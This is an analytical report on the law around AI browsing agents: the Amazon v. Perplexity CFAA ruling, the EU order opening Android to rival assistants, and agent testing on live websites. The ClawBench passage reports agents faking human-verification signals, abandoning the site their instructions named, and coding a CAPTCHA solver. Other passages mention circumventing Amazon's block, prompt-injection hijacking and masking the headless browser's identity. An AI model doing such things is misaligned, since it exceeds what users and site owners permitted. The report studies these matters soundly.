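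On 19 August, Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, and Kaba's letter of 31 October gave him until the following Monday to comply. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

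If Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity plainly knew it was unwelcome. That knowledge would help Amazon prove that any access was unauthorized and deliberate, but it doesn't show that the access was Perplexity's.

### The injunction that never took effect

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts during the case. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

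Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in northern California granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found that Comet was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that the customers could not give permission on Amazon's behalf. This reasoning came from *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook's refusal overrode its users' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied it to AI agents before.

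Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and from using any accounts for that purpose. As Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains, she also ordered Perplexity to delete customer data that its agent had collected from password-protected pages.

The lawyer Kieran McCarthy called her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. That is harsh, because she followed the closest precedent from the court above her, in which the users had also consented. But in her short order, she considered whether Perplexity had permission to access Amazon's computers without first properly examining whether Perplexity had accessed them at all.

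Perplexity appealed the next day. On 17 March, when the injunction was due to take effect, two Ninth Circuit judges paused it while the appeal is pending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Three other judges heard the arguments on 11 June. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

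### Why the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity

The judges, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, did not adopt the key analogy. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) follows the opinion's reasoning.

Smith took his definition of access from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court had described it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. He first concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system directly, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. He based this on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's description of Comet, which he thought explained the system "most clearly".

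Smith then considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool ..." he wrote. The Assistant therefore couldn't be the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

Even if the Assistant is a tool, the court still had to decide who was using it, because people often break into places with tools and the statutory definition of "whoever" includes companies. The court decided that the customer was using it. Perplexity received her screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges held that those activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry.

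The choice is debatable. A driver who follows directions over the phone is still the one who drives into the car park, but the comparison is less convincing if the person giving directions can also turn the steering wheel. Perplexity's servers do something similar when they send the Assistant instructions on where to go. Perplexity's software determines much of how to carry out the customer's request.

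Smith concluded that *Power Ventures* didn't control the outcome, mainly because, according to Cooley, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The judges in that case had also focused on whether Power had permission, and had largely assumed that it had accessed Facebook's servers.

*BrandTotal* was closer in one respect, because the defendant's browser extension had not communicated with Meta's servers either. However, Smith acknowledged that the Assistant did more than passively record data. Ropes & Gray read the lack of direct contact between the two companies' servers as decisive.

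Smith supported this conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil. Holding Perplexity liable would have required a "novel interpretation" of a statute meant to punish hackers. It could also have made Comet's users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, which Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have intended.

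### The Californian claim and the balance of harms

The CDAFA gave Amazon a better argument than the CFAA did. The CDAFA covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone to access it, and its definition of access includes instructing a computer and causing input to it. Perplexity's instructions lead to clicks that send requests to Amazon's servers, so Perplexity arguably causes input there.

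The court accepted that California's definition may be broader but said it still focused on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. It treated the customer as that person and rejected the state claim for the same reason as the federal one. This reasoning is weak because the customer and Perplexity can both cause access. The customer starts the task, and Perplexity's servers cause the particular requests that follow.

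Amazon also failed to show that it needed urgent protection. It had argued that Comet's agent gave customers a worse experience because it might not pick the best price or delivery method. Kaba wrote in the letter, for example, that Comet did not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Smith considered this more abstract than the harm a retailer suffers when customers receive the wrong product. Customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a bad choice.

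He found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks limited, while an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court vacated the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney.

### What the court left undecided

Smith wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Having decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, the judges did not need to decide much else. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) identifies most of the open issues:

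- Authorization. If a developer does access a shop's computers, a court may still have to decide whether its customers' permission is enough. *Power Ventures* remains good law in the Ninth Circuit, so a developer that has received a refusal would be in a difficult position.
- Loss. The court did not decide whether Amazon had lost the $5,000 it needs to sue. Amazon relies on the cost of tracing Comet's activity and building barriers against it. Kaba's letter points out that the judge in *BrandTotal* refused to rule out investigative costs.
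- Other claims. Perplexity could still be liable in tort or contract, or under the ban on circumventing technical measures.
- Other agents. A developer that controls its agent more closely, or whose servers contact the shop directly, could be the one accessing it.

The court was predicting who would win from only an early record, so a trial could produce different findings about Comet. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". Amazon then relied more heavily on its contracts.

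### Amazon tries again

On 18 August Amazon petitioned for a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, FindLaw reports. Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court denied the petition on 10 September.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Meta's Muse. Constantin reports in The Next Web, a technology news site, that the complaint accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Proof that they did would remove the main factual basis for the August ruling.

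It might make *Power Ventures* much harder for the judges to distinguish, but it would not win the case for Amazon by itself. Amazon would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized and that it had lost enough money.

The contract claims don't depend on who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024, which could help show that it once accepted Amazon's terms, but not necessarily that those terms cover what Comet's users do now.

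No court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

### Would the ruling protect other kinds of agent?

An agent has the best legal protection when it runs entirely on the customer's device, because the platform owner would struggle to show that the agent's developer had accessed anything. Comet runs only partly on the device, since Perplexity's servers choose its actions. Microsoft's Fara-7B can run entirely on the customer's PC, without sending screenshots to its developer or receiving instructions from it.

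Running the browser in the developer's cloud is legally riskier. The developer's own computer contacts the shop, stores the login cookie and receives the pages, so the facts look much more like those of *Power Ventures*. Cooley expects agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay to face more risk. ChatGPT's cloud browser works this way, and Muse probably does too, because each customer's copy runs on Meta's servers.

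A cloud developer could respond that the customer operates the browser and the developer only hosts it. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman points to *Cablevision*, where the court held that customers of a television recording service made the copies themselves because they had pressed the button. But Power's users had also asked Power to act for them, and Power still lost once Facebook had refused permission.

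The ruling is hardest to apply to an agent that acts on a schedule, because the Ninth Circuit stressed that Comet's Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*). Suppose a grocery customer once told her agent to keep the kitchen stocked, and it now shops every week without asking her.

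If the customer specified the shop, the day and the shopping list, a court could treat each visit as hers, much as a standing order at a bank is still the account holder's payment. But if she left all these choices to the agent, it is hard to say that she intentionally accessed a shop she had never heard of. The shop would argue that the developer intentionally accessed it, since the developer's system chose it.

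A third possibility is that nobody committed an offence. The CFAA requires that a person intentionally access a computer, and perhaps neither the customer nor anyone at the developer intended that particular visit. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court avoided the question by finding that the customer was in charge. Future courts may not be able to, especially if the agent runs in the cloud because the customer's laptop is off at night.

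The ruling gives developers a legal reason to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises them to design agents this way. Platform owners could find such agents harder to recognise than agents that browse from a data centre. A developer could still label its agent's requests, but the ruling gives it no incentive to do so.

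### How good were the arguments?

Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the shop, so the court should attribute the Assistant's actions to Perplexity. This description of the product is fairly accurate, because people use a shopping agent so that they don't have to decide each step themselves.

The weakness of Amazon's theory is that many useful programs also act for people on websites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the theory would let website owners forbid password managers and screen readers. It cited a 2020 letter in which Facebook threatened the makers of a browser that changed how users experienced Facebook's site. Amazon could reply that a screen reader doesn't choose what to buy. A court could have imposed liability only on developers whose servers select the agent's actions, which would have spared most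 of the programs the Foundation wanted to protect.

Amazon had a stronger case for wanting agents to identify themselves. In its letter, it cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and that the agent would follow a phishing email to a malicious website. A shop that can recognise an agent can at least watch for signs that someone has hijacked it. But Amazon was using a hacking statute to make agents identify themselves, which would also have let it exclude a competitor.

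Perplexity won on its best argument, that none of its computers had accessed Amazon's. It also compared the Assistant to the autofill feature that enters a customer's address or card number. This understates what the agent does, because autofill enters information the customer has already chosen, whereas the Assistant may choose the product. In its opening brief, summarised in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), Perplexity argued that the agent acts no differently from a person using a browser.

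Perplexity's technical argument, taken to its limit, would let a developer control everything an agent did and escape liability by routing the commands through a customer's laptop. The Ninth Circuit guarded against this by leaving open cases in which the developer has more control, but it didn't say how much control would be too much. Goldman calls the line "undefined and currently invisible" and expects inconsistent results and high defence costs.

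Perplexity also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. The accusation may have some merit, given how much Amazon earns from advertising. Courts don't consider an owner's motive when deciding whether someone accessed the owner's computers without authorization, but motive is more relevant to whether an injunction would serve the public.

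The groups that supported Perplexity had mixed success. The Foundation, whose co-signatories included the browser maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI, persuaded the judges with its technical description. Its other main argument was that *hiQ* protected Comet on most of Amazon's pages, which are public. The court did not rely on this argument. Amazon conceded that the CFAA does not cover public websites, but Comet also entered customers' accounts.

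Karr and colleagues, writing for civil-liberties groups, argued that a service acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". They added that the user is then the one acting, with the help of a tool, and the court decided something close to this. Their argument from consent is weaker, because Power also had its users' consent.

Associations of retailers, airlines, news publishers and software companies filed briefs too.

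### What can Amazon do to the customer?

The Ninth Circuit wanted to spare customers from criminal liability, but its reasoning could make them the obvious defendants if their access to Amazon's computers turned out to be unauthorized. Under Amazon's theory, customers who shopped with Comet might have been helping Perplexity break in, whereas the court reasoned that the customers themselves access Amazon's computers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users, but the court did not decide this.

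An Amazon customer sued under the CFAA would have a good defence as long as her account was open. Amazon gave her the account, she uses her own password, and under *Power Ventures* breaking a website's terms does not alone violate the CFAA. Amazon would also have to show that she caused it $5,000 of loss within a year, which is difficult when the only activity is one person's shopping.

A personal warning could weaken that defence. In its message to Muse's users, Amazon calls the agent unauthorized but doesn't withdraw their own permission to shop. If Amazon wrote to a customer to end that permission, and she then sent an agent back into her account, her position would be closer to Power's after Facebook's letter. Even then, prosecutors seem unlikely to pursue someone for buying groceries.

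The customer's contract with Amazon is the more realistic concern, since Amazon can close her account without going to court. Perplexity has a strong incentive to argue that only customers agreed to Amazon's terms. If that defence succeeds and the tort claims also fail, Amazon could only block the agent or punish its own customers for using it.

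## What must Google open to rival AI assistants in Europe, and who certifies them?

The August ruling protected Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit, but it gave no developer a right to access a platform. EU law creates such a right for some operating systems. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the required changes. For the most powerful features, such as operating other apps through their screens, Google may first require an assistant to pass an eligibility check, whose terms Google will write.

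### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies, free of charge, "effective interoperability" with the features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own services and hardware use, as Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel. If Gemini can press the buttons in a taxi app, Google must let other assistants press them too, but it doesn't have to create new features for its rivals.

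The article's one exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures", which it must justify, to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its system. The DMA doesn't define integrity. A narrow reading covers only whether the operating system works properly, while a broad one also covers users' security and privacy.

This duty has applied to Android since March 2024, but Google and its rivals could disagree about what it meant for AI. The DMA lets the Commission settle such disagreements through specification proceedings, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper must do. The Commission opened proceedings on Android and AI on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures for comment on 27 April.

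The final decision binds Google. However, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), specification proceedings do not assess whether a company has broken the law and cannot lead to a fine. If Google missed a deadline, the Commission would need to open a separate case, in which it could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

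### What Google kept for Gemini

Before the decision, a rival assistant could run on an Android phone but had limited access to the phone's other features. Scott Morton lists what Google kept for its own services. A long press on the home button opened Google's tools, which could see what was on the screen. The chip that listens for "Hey Google" couldn't be used for other companies' wake words. Only the phone's default assistant could search the data that apps had stored in Android's central index.

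Google also kept to itself Computer Control, the Android function that lets an assistant operate other apps. Rivals had no good substitute because the Play store limits accessibility functions.

Gemini was "pretty bad at using apps on your behalf" when the feature first appeared, on Samsung's Galaxy S26, according to a report quoted in Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026). Even a weak product can benefit from having no competitors. Scott Morton points out that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone has no other way to reach them. Meanwhile, Google can learn from how people use Gemini.

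### The 11 features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) sets out 11 features in four groups:

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Eligibility check allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over the current screen and use what is on it | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Wake when the user says its name, even with the display off | No |
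| Context | Centralised access to apps' data | Search data that apps store on the phone and have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Perform tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
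| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating the user | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as display brightness | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use AI models built into Android, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Run its own models with the same access to hardware as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

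*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on the competition-law blog of legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, counts 12 features, compared with 13 in the April draft. The difference seems to come from how the features are classified. The draft listed access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, as a separate feature, and the Commission now includes it under structured on-device integration. The final decision also drops the separate feature for proactive suggestions, although assistants can still make them under context-aware intelligence.

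Several general rules apply to every feature. Google must provide access on all Android devices, including those made by other companies, and it can't require an assistant to be the phone's default. When Google adds something new to one of these features for Gemini, rivals must get it at the same time. Google also can't use extra settings and warnings to make a rival's access harder to turn on. Scott Morton regards this last rule as a lesson from earlier competition cases, in which platforms used burdensome permissions to defeat users' choices.

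The Commission gave Google more time than it had first proposed. The April draft would have required Google to open many of the features by 1 January 2027. The final deadline is the release of Android 18 or 1 August 2027, whichever comes first. Google has until the release of Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

### What screen automation allows

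Screen automation is the feature that matters most for computer-use agents. The assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window, reads the screen and imitates taps, while the user does something else. In the Commission's example, a user asks the assistant to order everything on her shopping list, and it reads the list in one app and orders each item in the supermarket's app.

Structured on-device integration is more limited because it works only with tasks that the other app's owner has chosen to offer. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. An AI assistant could therefore shop in a supermarket's app even if the supermarket has built nothing for AI assistants.

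But the decision binds Google, not the supermarket, which can still ban agents in its terms, close the customer's account or try to detect the automation. A rival assistant in Europe could lose access to popular apps, as Doubao did in China. If Android lets an app's owner block Gemini, Google could presumably apply the same setting to rival assistants.

### How the eligibility check will work

The Commission allows Google to limit five of the 11 features, because they are sensitive, to assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. The five are screen automation, structured on-device integration, system integration, centralised access to apps' data, and context-aware intelligence. Google's conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and it can't add commercial demands.

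The list of restricted features is a little odd, because an assistant that fails the check could still receive live microphone and camera input with the user's consent, but could not use system integration to dim the screen. The Commission seems to have worried more about what an assistant can do, and what it can collect from many apps at once, than about how private a single source of data is. Android already asks users for permission before an app records them, which may also explain the choice.

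The check will come into force in stages:

1. By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms, on which the Commission and other companies can comment.
2. By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
3. Each application must receive an answer within four weeks.
4. By 1 August 2027, the features themselves must be available.

A developer that applies on the first day should therefore have its answer by the end of May, leaving about two months to fix any problems before the final deadline for opening the features.

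The Wolters Kluwer commentary quotes some of the conditions Google may set. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities in AI systems and have "policies and processes to monitor and assess" how well the assistant resists them.

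Prompt injection is presumably one of the key agentic risks, but adequate protection against it is harder to define. Good results like Anthropic's against known attacks may not carry over to new ones. Google's terms will have to specify which attacks an assistant is tested against, how often it may fail and who runs the tests. Otherwise, two certifiers could disagree about the same assistant.

The condition on reasoning is hard to justify as a security measure. A simple program that follows fixed rules may be safer than an advanced model, because it won't follow instructions in the text of a page. The Commission provides a separate process for services that don't use AI, but a modest AI assistant might not qualify under either process.

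The Commission also doesn't say that Gemini must pass the check. If Gemini doesn't go through it, rivals will struggle to show that Google demands more of them than of itself.

### How independent are the certifiers?

According to the Commission, "independent third parties" will certify assistants alongside Google. But according to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, Google approves each certification authority, can revoke an assistant's certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals against these decisions. This makes the certifiers seem less independent, because even honest and competent ones would know that they need Google's approval to do this work.

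Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant, but only if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. The commentary's objections are that the decision sets no clear standard of proof and that Play Protect, Google's existing tool for disabling harmful Android apps, has a record of false alarms.

Some emergency power seems necessary. If attackers took over an assistant and began emptying people's bank accounts, Google should be able to cut it off without waiting for a regulator. But even a short mistaken suspension could lose a small developer many of its customers. A quick appeal would help more than a tighter definition of evidence, and appeals go first to a body that Google has appointed. The developer could also complain to the Commission or go to a national court, but neither is likely to act within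 days.

### Could a researcher with no product qualify?

Probably not, if she only wants to study other companies' assistants. The check applies to an assistant and its developer, so she has nothing to submit. She can install a certified assistant and watch it work, like any other user, but she would still need to follow its developer's terms.

A university group that built its own assistant around a downloadable model would have a better argument. The known conditions don't require an assistant to have customers or earn money, and Google may not add commercial demands. The group would still need documented procedures for monitoring vulnerabilities, which would be demanding for a small team. It might also have to show that it provides a service, because Article 6(7) protects "providers of services" and hardware, and a prototype used only in the laboratory may not count as a service.

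There is also a practical problem for researchers. They may want to compare a well-protected assistant with a deliberately weakened one to find out which safeguards matter, but the weakened version would almost certainly not qualify as adequately hardened.

The decision requires Google to let developers try the new access, including through beta tests, but the Commission describes this as a step before developers offer the features to users. It doesn't mention researchers. Google could add a research category to the draft terms due in February 2027, and universities could ask for one during the consultation.

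### Why the Commission refused Apple the same discretion

The Commission had been much stricter with Apple sixteen months earlier, in its decision of 19 March 2025 on access to iPhone features for connected devices such as headphones and smartwatches. Apple wanted to protect its users too, but the Commission held that deciding which companies benefit from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper".

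The Commission gave two main reasons, which the Wolters Kluwer commentary quotes. First, legislators had considered letting gatekeepers rely on cybersecurity and data protection under this article, but chose integrity alone. Second, trust is subjective. If Apple could exclude companies it didn't trust, nobody outside Apple could check whether distrust was the real reason.

The April 2026 draft for Android broadly followed this approach. It covered 13 features without the certification regime, and Scott Morton, writing before the final decision, called it "substantive and well-targeted". The eligibility check appeared only in July, and its conditions come close to a test of whether Google can trust the developer. Keeping up with new vulnerabilities, which is one requirement, is some evidence that a company is careful but weak evidence of whether its assistant will damage Android.

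The commentary offers two explanations for the change. The Commission may have thought that an integrity check run by Google would cause no extra friction, which the commentary considers unlikely. Or it may have decided that AI agents are risky in a way that headphones are not. The second is a good reason for different treatment, because hijacked headphones might leak a conversation, while a hijacked assistant with screen automation could read a bank's security code in one app and use it in another. But it fits badly with the Commission's earlier claim that legislators had ruled out security as a justification. The Commission could reply that a hijacked assistant also threatens the integrity of the system, since Android is no longer doing what its owner wants.

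### A safety check, or a gate handed back to a competitor?

Some critics of the April draft favour a check of some kind. Apple (2026) told the Commission that the draft would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", including accidental audio recording, and would conflict with EU cybersecurity law. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the Commission could impose similar measures on the iPhone. But experts interviewed for BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) also thought that opening operating systems to outside services could be dangerous, though some doubted that privacy was Google's main motive.

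EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of European free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise before the final decision. Any assistant would get the same access as ordinary apps, and deeper access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Google would then not set the criteria. But most of the act's obligations start only in December 2027, four months after Google must open the features. The act also sets general security requirements and wasn't written with prompt injection in mind.

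The Wolters Kluwer commentary interprets the decision as letting Google keep one of its controls over rivals' access. Most of an assistant's usefulness comes from understanding the user's situation and acting on it, which the five restricted features cover. Until a rival passes the check, users can call it up by name but can't have it shop for them in another app. Google has reason to set demanding terms and interpret them strictly, and phrases like "adequately hardened" give it room to do so.

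There is a stronger case for checking assistants than for putting Google in charge of the check. Google knows Android best, and users will blame it if an assistant goes wrong, but it also sells the product that rivals want to replace. The four-week limit and the ban on commercial demands reduce the risk of abuse, but Google could still set a standard that only two or three large companies could afford to meet. This leaves open whether certification by a platform owner makes agents safer.

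Rivals will also find it harder to see whether Google is complying. The April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final decision requires a public version of the final report on each feature, and of other reports only if the Commission requests one.

The Commission also dropped some requirements for specific APIs and asked for equivalent results instead. This gives Google useful freedom in how it builds the features, but it makes compliance harder to check. A developer can test a documented interface by calling it, while proving that a rival gets the same results as Gemini takes careful side-by-side testing.

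### Google's challenge in court

Google had opposed the measures from the start. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that Google warned in July that giving outside apps deep permissions would bypass safety guardrails in the phone's hardware. On 28 September, Google Ireland and Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26.

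Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also argues that Android is already open. It is open in that anyone can write an Android app, including an AI assistant. But only Google's services could use Computer Control, so the argument is a poor answer to the complaint about it.

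The security argument is more serious, but the eligibility check addresses part of it. Google may refuse an assistant that can't resist attacks and suspend one that starts causing harm. The argument is stronger for features with no check, such as ambient data, where Google must rely mainly on users' consent and general EU law. Much of Google's public criticism concerns a separate decision made the same day, which requires it to share search data with rival search engines.

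The court challenge doesn't suspend Google's duty to comply, as the technology news site Notebookcheck points out. The General Court can order a suspension but had apparently not done so by early December 2026. Google therefore has to publish its draft terms in February, even though it has asked the court to cancel the decision that requires them. A judgment could easily come after August 2027, when rival assistants should already be using the features.

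### What about the iPhone?

Article 6(7) also applies to Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems, but the Commission has not adopted an equivalent decision on AI assistants for them. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would not launch its new Siri assistant on those devices in the EU, and blamed the DMA.

Withholding the new Siri in Europe helps Apple legally, because a gatekeeper must share the features its own services use. If Siri can't operate other apps on a European iPhone, rivals have less to demand. European users get neither Apple's assistant nor an equally capable competitor. Scott Morton expects Apple won't want to wait long before selling phones with the new Siri in such a large market. Once Apple sells them there, the dispute over what Google must open on Android is likely to recur over the iPhone.

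Article 6(7) also applies to Microsoft's Windows, but the Commission has not specified what Microsoft must share with rival AI agents. Specifying this is less urgent because Windows already lets installed programs read the screen and control the mouse.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Under Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act, which took full effect on 18 December 2025, Apple and Google may not prevent other companies' apps from using a smartphone's operating-system functions with the same performance as their own apps get. Unlike Article 6(7), the Japanese law expressly allows exceptions for cybersecurity, privacy and the protection of young people, if no less restrictive measure would work. Japanese regulators therefore don't need to interpret "integrity" broadly to justify a security check.

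The law has already had a small effect on assistants. Apple began letting iPhone users in Japan assign the side button to a rival voice assistant. This resembles the invocation features in the EU decision, but the button only opens the assistant and doesn't let it operate other apps.

The United Kingdom has moved more cautiously. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in mobile platforms. This status lets the CMA impose an interoperability duty but doesn't create one by itself. In February 2026, instead of imposing one, the CMA put forward commitments from the two companies. Apple's included a process for developers to request access to iPhone features. A British developer can therefore ask Apple for something like screen automation but has no general right to receive it.

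### Owners and websites with no such duty

Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, but not websites or ordinary apps, even those a gatekeeper owns. At the end of 2025, the European Commission supervised seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon is on the list because of its marketplace and advertising business, so the article gives Perplexity no right to use Comet in Amazon's European shops. Nor does it give anyone a right to operate Booking.com, Facebook or TikTok through an agent.

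eBay isn't a gatekeeper at all. Neither are the online grocer, the customer's bank, or most companies that sell business software. They can refuse agents without having to justify themselves under the DMA, although other laws, such as general competition law, may still apply. Apple's macOS also falls outside the article, because the Commission has not designated it. The United States has no comparable statute, so American developers depend on owners' permission or on the limits of the owners' other legal powers.

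Article 6(9) of the DMA gives a gatekeeper's customers a narrower right. Amazon, for example, must let a European customer authorise another company to receive her data, free of charge and in real time. With her authorisation, an agent's developer could obtain her past orders and work out what she usually buys, but it would still need Amazon's permission to order anything.

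## Where can computer-use agents be tested?

A tester can run a computer-use agent on a live website, in a replica environment, or in real software on her own computers. Live websites are the most realistic, but their owners can block the agent. A tester needs nobody's permission to run a replica, although building one may mean copying an owner's pages. The owner's licence for installed software limits how the tester may use it.

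### Tests on live websites

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues describe how they built Online-Mind2Web, the live test that Microsoft later used for Fara-1.5. They checked 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They then assembled 300 tasks on 136 websites from the remaining tasks and new ones, leaving out websites whose CAPTCHAs or other strong bot protection would have stopped the agents. Of the six agents they tested in 2025, OpenAI's Operator did best, completing 61% of the tasks, while four completed only about 30%.

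Leaving out protected websites made sense for measuring how well agents navigate, but the score then covers only websites that don't block agents, and that list goes out of date. When Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks for *WebHarbor* (2026), bot detection blocked about 38% of them. Where their browsers ran may explain part of the difference.

Testers also disagree about how to score blocked tasks. Wang and colleagues exclude them, which measures the agent's skill. Counting them as failures instead measures how useful the agent would be to a customer. The scoring method can affect results more than the choice of model does. If websites block 38% of tasks, an agent that completes 70% of the rest completes only 43% of the full set.

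Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, count blocked tasks as failures. They wanted to test purchases, bookings and job applications on 144 live platforms without placing any real orders, so they intercept the last step:

1. A person completes the task in a monitored browser and identifies the request that would commit it, such as the one that places the order.
2. The agent attempts the same task with an invented customer's details.
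3. Monitoring software lets the agent's ordinary requests through to the website.
4. If the agent sends the committing request, the software records it and blocks it before the website receives it.
5. An AI judge compares the agent's run with the person's.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks in April 2026. Anti-bot measures contributed to eight of the 26 Sonnet failures that the researchers examined closely. Newer models would probably plan and click better, but websites can still block them.

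Some of the failures would interest a safety tester. On the property site Zillow, an agent running on the model GLM-5 met a button that visitors must press and hold to prove they are human. It tried to fake the mouse and touch signals, then gave up and went to a different rental site, although its instructions named Zillow. On Overleaf, a site for writing documents, Sonnet spent part of its time writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA. Tasks without CAPTCHAs would not have revealed this behaviour.

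Zhang and colleagues say that their materials are not meant for bypassing anti-bot systems or terms of service, and they ask researchers to respect websites' policies. Their judge's instructions seem to conflict with this, because an agent that meets a CAPTCHA must try to solve it and fails the test if it can't. An agent tested on Amazon would have to break the shop's rules to pass.

### How many websites block automated browsers?

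For *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann visited the home pages of 10,000 popular websites with automated versions of Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. About 15% of the websites blocked Chromium when it ran without a window, and about 7% blocked each of the other three setups. The researchers attribute the blocking to bot detection at 82% of the blocked sites. The rest may have refused visitors from certain places or had technical faults.

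Chromium did worse without a window mainly because it then identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome". The researchers removed that word and revisited the websites that had blocked only this browser. Of the 784 that responded, 75% no longer blocked it. A tester might be tempted to do the same, despite the legal risks of disguising an agent.

A website's security provider had a large effect on whether it blocked the browsers, while its popularity had almost none. Among websites served through Cloudflare, 37% blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26% of those served through its competitor Akamai. Cloudflare switches on bot protection by default for customers on its free plan, so some owners may be excluding testers without having decided to. They might make an exception if a tester asked.

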